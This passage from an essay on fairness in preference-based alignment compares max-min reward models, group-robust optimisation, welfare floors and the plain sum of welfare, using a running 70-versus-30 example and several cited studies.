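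When the first group was ten times as large, the single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 42 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The max-min model was much more accurate for the second group and no less accurate for the first. But it learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where the second group gains 8 points instead of 15.

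### When the minority is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the max-min method does worse for a minority as the minority's share of the data shrinks. In their version of the film-review test, the minority needed about 20 per cent of the data before it came close to parity with the majority. The method can train the language model to satisfy the minority's preferences, but with few labels it estimates those preferences poorly.

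Their solution is to learn features from everyone's labels and then estimate only how much each group cares about each feature. The error in a group's estimated rewards then depends mainly on the size of the whole dataset. If the estimate used only the group's own labels, a group that supplied 1 per cent of the total would face an error roughly ten times as large, because this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

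With a 1 per cent minority, the new method raised the minority's average score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. The results were less consistent for maths problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed explanations. When the minority supplied 5 per cent of the data, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.29, but when it supplied 15 per cent, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Sharing features helps most when a group has too few labels to learn from separately. It may not help much if the group cares about something that nobody else does.

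### Limiting the largest loss

Comparing rewards between groups requires a common scale, which is hard to justify. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare prediction errors instead. They train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, to minimise

max over groups g of L_g(π)

The loss L_g(π) is the average of −log p over group g's labels, where p is the probability the model gives to the choice a person actually made. Minimising the largest of these group losses is the same as minimising a weighted average of them while an opponent picks the weights that make the average largest. In practice, the algorithm raises a group's weight as its losses accumulate.

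Ramesh and colleagues used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to test a variant with a different loss. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model, on prompts that stated the country, so it could learn a different answer for each. The method gave more weight to the two countries that started out with lower accuracy. It reduced the largest loss and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted countries.

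A loss of this kind has the same meaning for every group, but training can't remove every cause of a high loss. If a group's members split 70 to 30 on every comparison, its average loss can't fall below 0.61. If another group splits 99 to 1, its loss could be as low as 0.06. The largest loss is 0.61 whether the second group's loss is 0.06 or 0.60, so the objective does not reward serving the second group well.

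Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make this criticism and propose comparing each group's welfare with the best that group could get. For group k, they use the ratio W*_k / W_k(π), where W_k(π) is the group's average welfare and W*_k is the highest average any single mix of answers could give it. A ratio of 1 means the group does as well as if developers had chosen one mix for it alone. Their algorithm aims to keep this ratio low for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and can give members of different groups different answers.

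The method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with people grouped by traits such as age, coffee expertise and whether they had children. The worst group's score averaged 1.08, meaning it got roughly 93 per cent of its best possible welfare. A method that chose one mix for the whole population scored 1.28, worse than serving the coffees at random (1.12).

Giving people different answers can remove the conflict. If the 70 people who prefer A get A and the 30 who prefer B get B, utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of leximin are all satisfied. This doesn't work when one decision affects everyone, as when a model helps decide who gets a kidney. A group that does as well as it can may also still do very badly. If each group's score is its highest possible welfare divided by its actual welfare, a group that has 2 and could not have more scores a perfect 1, while a group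 that has 80 and could have 100 scores 1.25 and appears to be the one in need of help.

### A floor under each person's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the sum of welfare as the objective but add a minimum for each person:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

Uₙ is how much person n gains from the model compared with choosing between the answers at random, wₙ is the weight on that gain, and bₙ is the person's floor. They prove that the solution also maximises a sum without floors, in which person n's gain has weight wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight ηₙ is never negative, and it is zero unless person n ends up exactly on their floor.

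In the earlier example, 70 people prefer A by 1 unit and 30 prefer B by 3. If the model always gives B instead of tossing a coin, each of the 70 loses half a unit on average and each of the 30 gains one and a half, for a total gain of 10. If nobody may lose more than a quarter of a unit relative to the coin toss, the model can give B at most 75 per cent of the time, and the total gain falls to 5.

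We could describe the same result by multiplying each of the 70 people's welfare by about 1.29. The two answers are then equally good, because 70 × 1.29 is about 90, and the floor determines how often to give each. If the floor allowed a loss of 0.6, it would not bind and the extra weight would be zero. The extra weight therefore comes from where the designer set the floor, so justifying why these people count for more requires justifying the floor.

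None of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data fell below the floor that Wojtowicz and colleagues set, but average welfare declined as the floors rose, mostly because of a small number of people whose floors were binding. Everyone else would have gained if one of these people had left the dataset.

Some of these people may have unusual preferences, but others may only seem to. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from an average of 57 comparisons, and the estimates correctly predicted about three-quarters of the choices they had not been fitted to. An error in the estimates can make a floor bind when nobody needs its protection, which leaves everyone else worse off.

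### Badly served or badly off?

The main difficulty with all these methods is that they measure how well the model serves people, not how well their lives go. Suppose an assistant is excellent at helping unemployed tenants with benefit forms but gives wealthy wine collectors poor advice. A method that raises the lowest reward will focus training on the wine advice. In the survey experiment, training would have put more weight on Japan than on Nigeria if the model had predicted Japanese answers less accurately than Nigerian ones, even though Japan is much richer.

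This can directly harm the worst-off. In the earlier case, the 70 have a welfare of 11 with A and 10 with B, while the 30 have 2 with A and 5 with B. To apply the max-min method, we have to choose a zero for each group's rewards, because labels give only differences. The table shows three natural choices, assuming we know the size of each person's gains and losses and the penalty for drifting is negligible.

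| Objective | How often the model gives B | Welfare of each of the 70 | Welfare of each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Max-min, each group's worst answer as zero | 25% | 10.75 | 2.75 |
| Max-min, a random answer as zero | 50% | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Max-min, each group's best answer as zero | 75% | 10.25 | 4.25 |
| Total welfare, nobody loses over 0.25 compared with a coin toss | 75% | 10.25 | 4.25 |
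| Max-min, actual welfare levels | 100% | 10 | 5 |

Maximising total welfare is as good for the worst-off here as a max-min rule that uses their actual levels of welfare. The other protections all take welfare from the 30 and give it to the 70, who were already better off. If the 30 were instead 50 units better off with either answer, these protections would move welfare towards the worse-off, but developers couldn't tell from the labels which case they were in.

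In the max-min rows that use rewards, the share of B ranges from 25 to 75 per cent only because the zero of the reward scale has moved. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose rewards would lead to the most varied mix of answers, which is usually the group that cares least about which answer it gets. That can be true only once the zeros are fixed, because adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave its preferred mix unchanged but could make another group's reward the lowest. If it is true, the max-min method tends to protect people with weak preferences, as in the second row of the table.

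The size of the unit used to score each group also matters. The researchers avoided this problem in the film-review and maths experiments by scoring both groups on scales they had built themselves, but developers with real users have no such scale.

### Who counts as a group?

The answer a max-min rule picks also depends on how developers divide people into groups. Suppose answer X gives four people rewards of 9, 1, 5 and 5, while answer Y gives them 4 each. If the first two people form one group and the last two another, X gives both groups an average of 5, so the rule picks X. If the first and third form one group and the second and fourth another, X gives averages of 7 and 3, so the rule picks Y. With everyone in a single group, the rule just maximises the average. With one person in each group, it is Rawls's maximin. A single person who dislikes every answer could then determine what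 everyone gets.

Groups inferred from labels bring together people with similar tastes, who may have very different lives. Poor people could be spread across all the groups, so that no group looks badly off on average. Developers could define groups by income or disability instead, but that requires information from outside the labels. Brodkey and colleagues chose their coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. This was reasonable for an experiment on coffee, but it would be much more contentious if the groups determined whose interests a widely used assistant protects.

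Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that group membership is often unobservable. They use pooled comparisons to work out what share of people could have each answer as their favourite, and aim to give each answer a probability roughly proportional to that share. With consistent labels from the 70 and the 30, the model would give B about 30 per cent of the time. This stops a majority from deciding everything and makes it harder for a group to gain influence by misreporting its preferences. But the worst-off have influence only in proportion to their numbers, and in our example each of the 30 would be at 2.9.

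### Choosing the baseline and the cost

A floor needs a baseline, and the designer's choice of baseline can determine the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several, including a random choice between the answers and the result of letting a randomly chosen person decide each question. If nobody may be worse off than under the baseline, the model in our example must give B half the time under the first baseline and 30 per cent of the time under the second. When two groups want opposite things, any change from the baseline hurts one of them, so a rule against making anyone worse off reproduces the baseline.

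A looser floor allows some change, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further increase in the floors reduces the total by at least as much as the last. They also consider a rule on which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough, with a weight of γ on the average gain and 1 − γ on the person's own. In our example, if B is always given, each of the 70 loses half a unit and the average rises by 0.1 units, so the rule allows it only if γ is at least 5/6. Few designers would know in advance whether it is reasonable to expect people to accept a weight that high.

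Ramesh and colleagues accept that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and could reduce average performance. They offer a parameter for trading worst-group performance against average performance but leave its value open. A prioritarian has the same problem in choosing how much extra weight to give the worse off, but that weight at least depends on how well people's lives go.

### Should a fair process decide?

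Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives power to whoever sets the floors and weights, but they don't say who that should be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel offers an approach to this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People will go on disagreeing about morality, so a developer who builds one doctrine into a widely used system imposes it on people who reject it. Gabriel argues that we should therefore look for principles that people with different moral views could endorse as fair, instead of trying to find the true morality and program it in.

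He considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for values, such as human rights, that people already share for different reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The third is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

This is a good reason for developers not to set the floors by themselves. It also suggests that floors would be better defined by whether people have things like food, shelter and medical care than by how well they would do if a chatbot chose its answers at random. People who agree on human rights agree that everyone should have those things, and hardly anyone considers it a right to do at least as well as that random baseline.

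It is less clear whether a fair process would favour the worst-off, because people's choices in the veil-of-ignorance experiments depended on which options they were offered. Voting on principles and pooling labels both raise the question of how much each person's view should count, and whether strongly held views should count for more.

Even if everyone agreed to help the worst-off, developers would still have to identify them. Participants in the AI-assistant experiment could see which players had few trees in their fields, but a set of labelled answers doesn't show who is worst off. A fair process may help most here by authorising developers to collect that information and limiting how they use it.

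### The case for keeping the plain sum

A developer might reasonably decide that these protections are not worth the trouble and instead try to estimate total welfare as accurately as possible. Pooled training often fails minorities because it discounts strong preferences. Correcting that would help anyone with a lot at stake, including many badly off people. In our example, the correction raises each of the 30 from 2 to 5, which is more than any protection based on rewards or losses achieves.

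Maximising the sum also requires fewer choices from the developer, who has to put people's gains and losses on a common scale, which is hard, but doesn't have to choose groups, baselines or floors. Nobody can gain extra weight by appearing dissatisfied, though people could still exaggerate how much they care. And if the purpose is to help poor people, taxes and public services can target them much more precisely than a chatbot's answers can.

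The last argument is strong for everyday questions about recipes or film reviews. It is weaker when a model helps allocate kidneys or advises on medical treatment, since money may not compensate those who lose out. It also assumes that governments will redistribute, which a developer can't count on.

Maximising the total favoured the worst-off in our example only because their combined gain was larger. If the 70 preferred A by 2 units each instead of 1, they would gain 140 units from A while the 30 lost 90. A model that maximised total welfare perfectly would then always give A and leave each of the 30 at 2 instead of 5.
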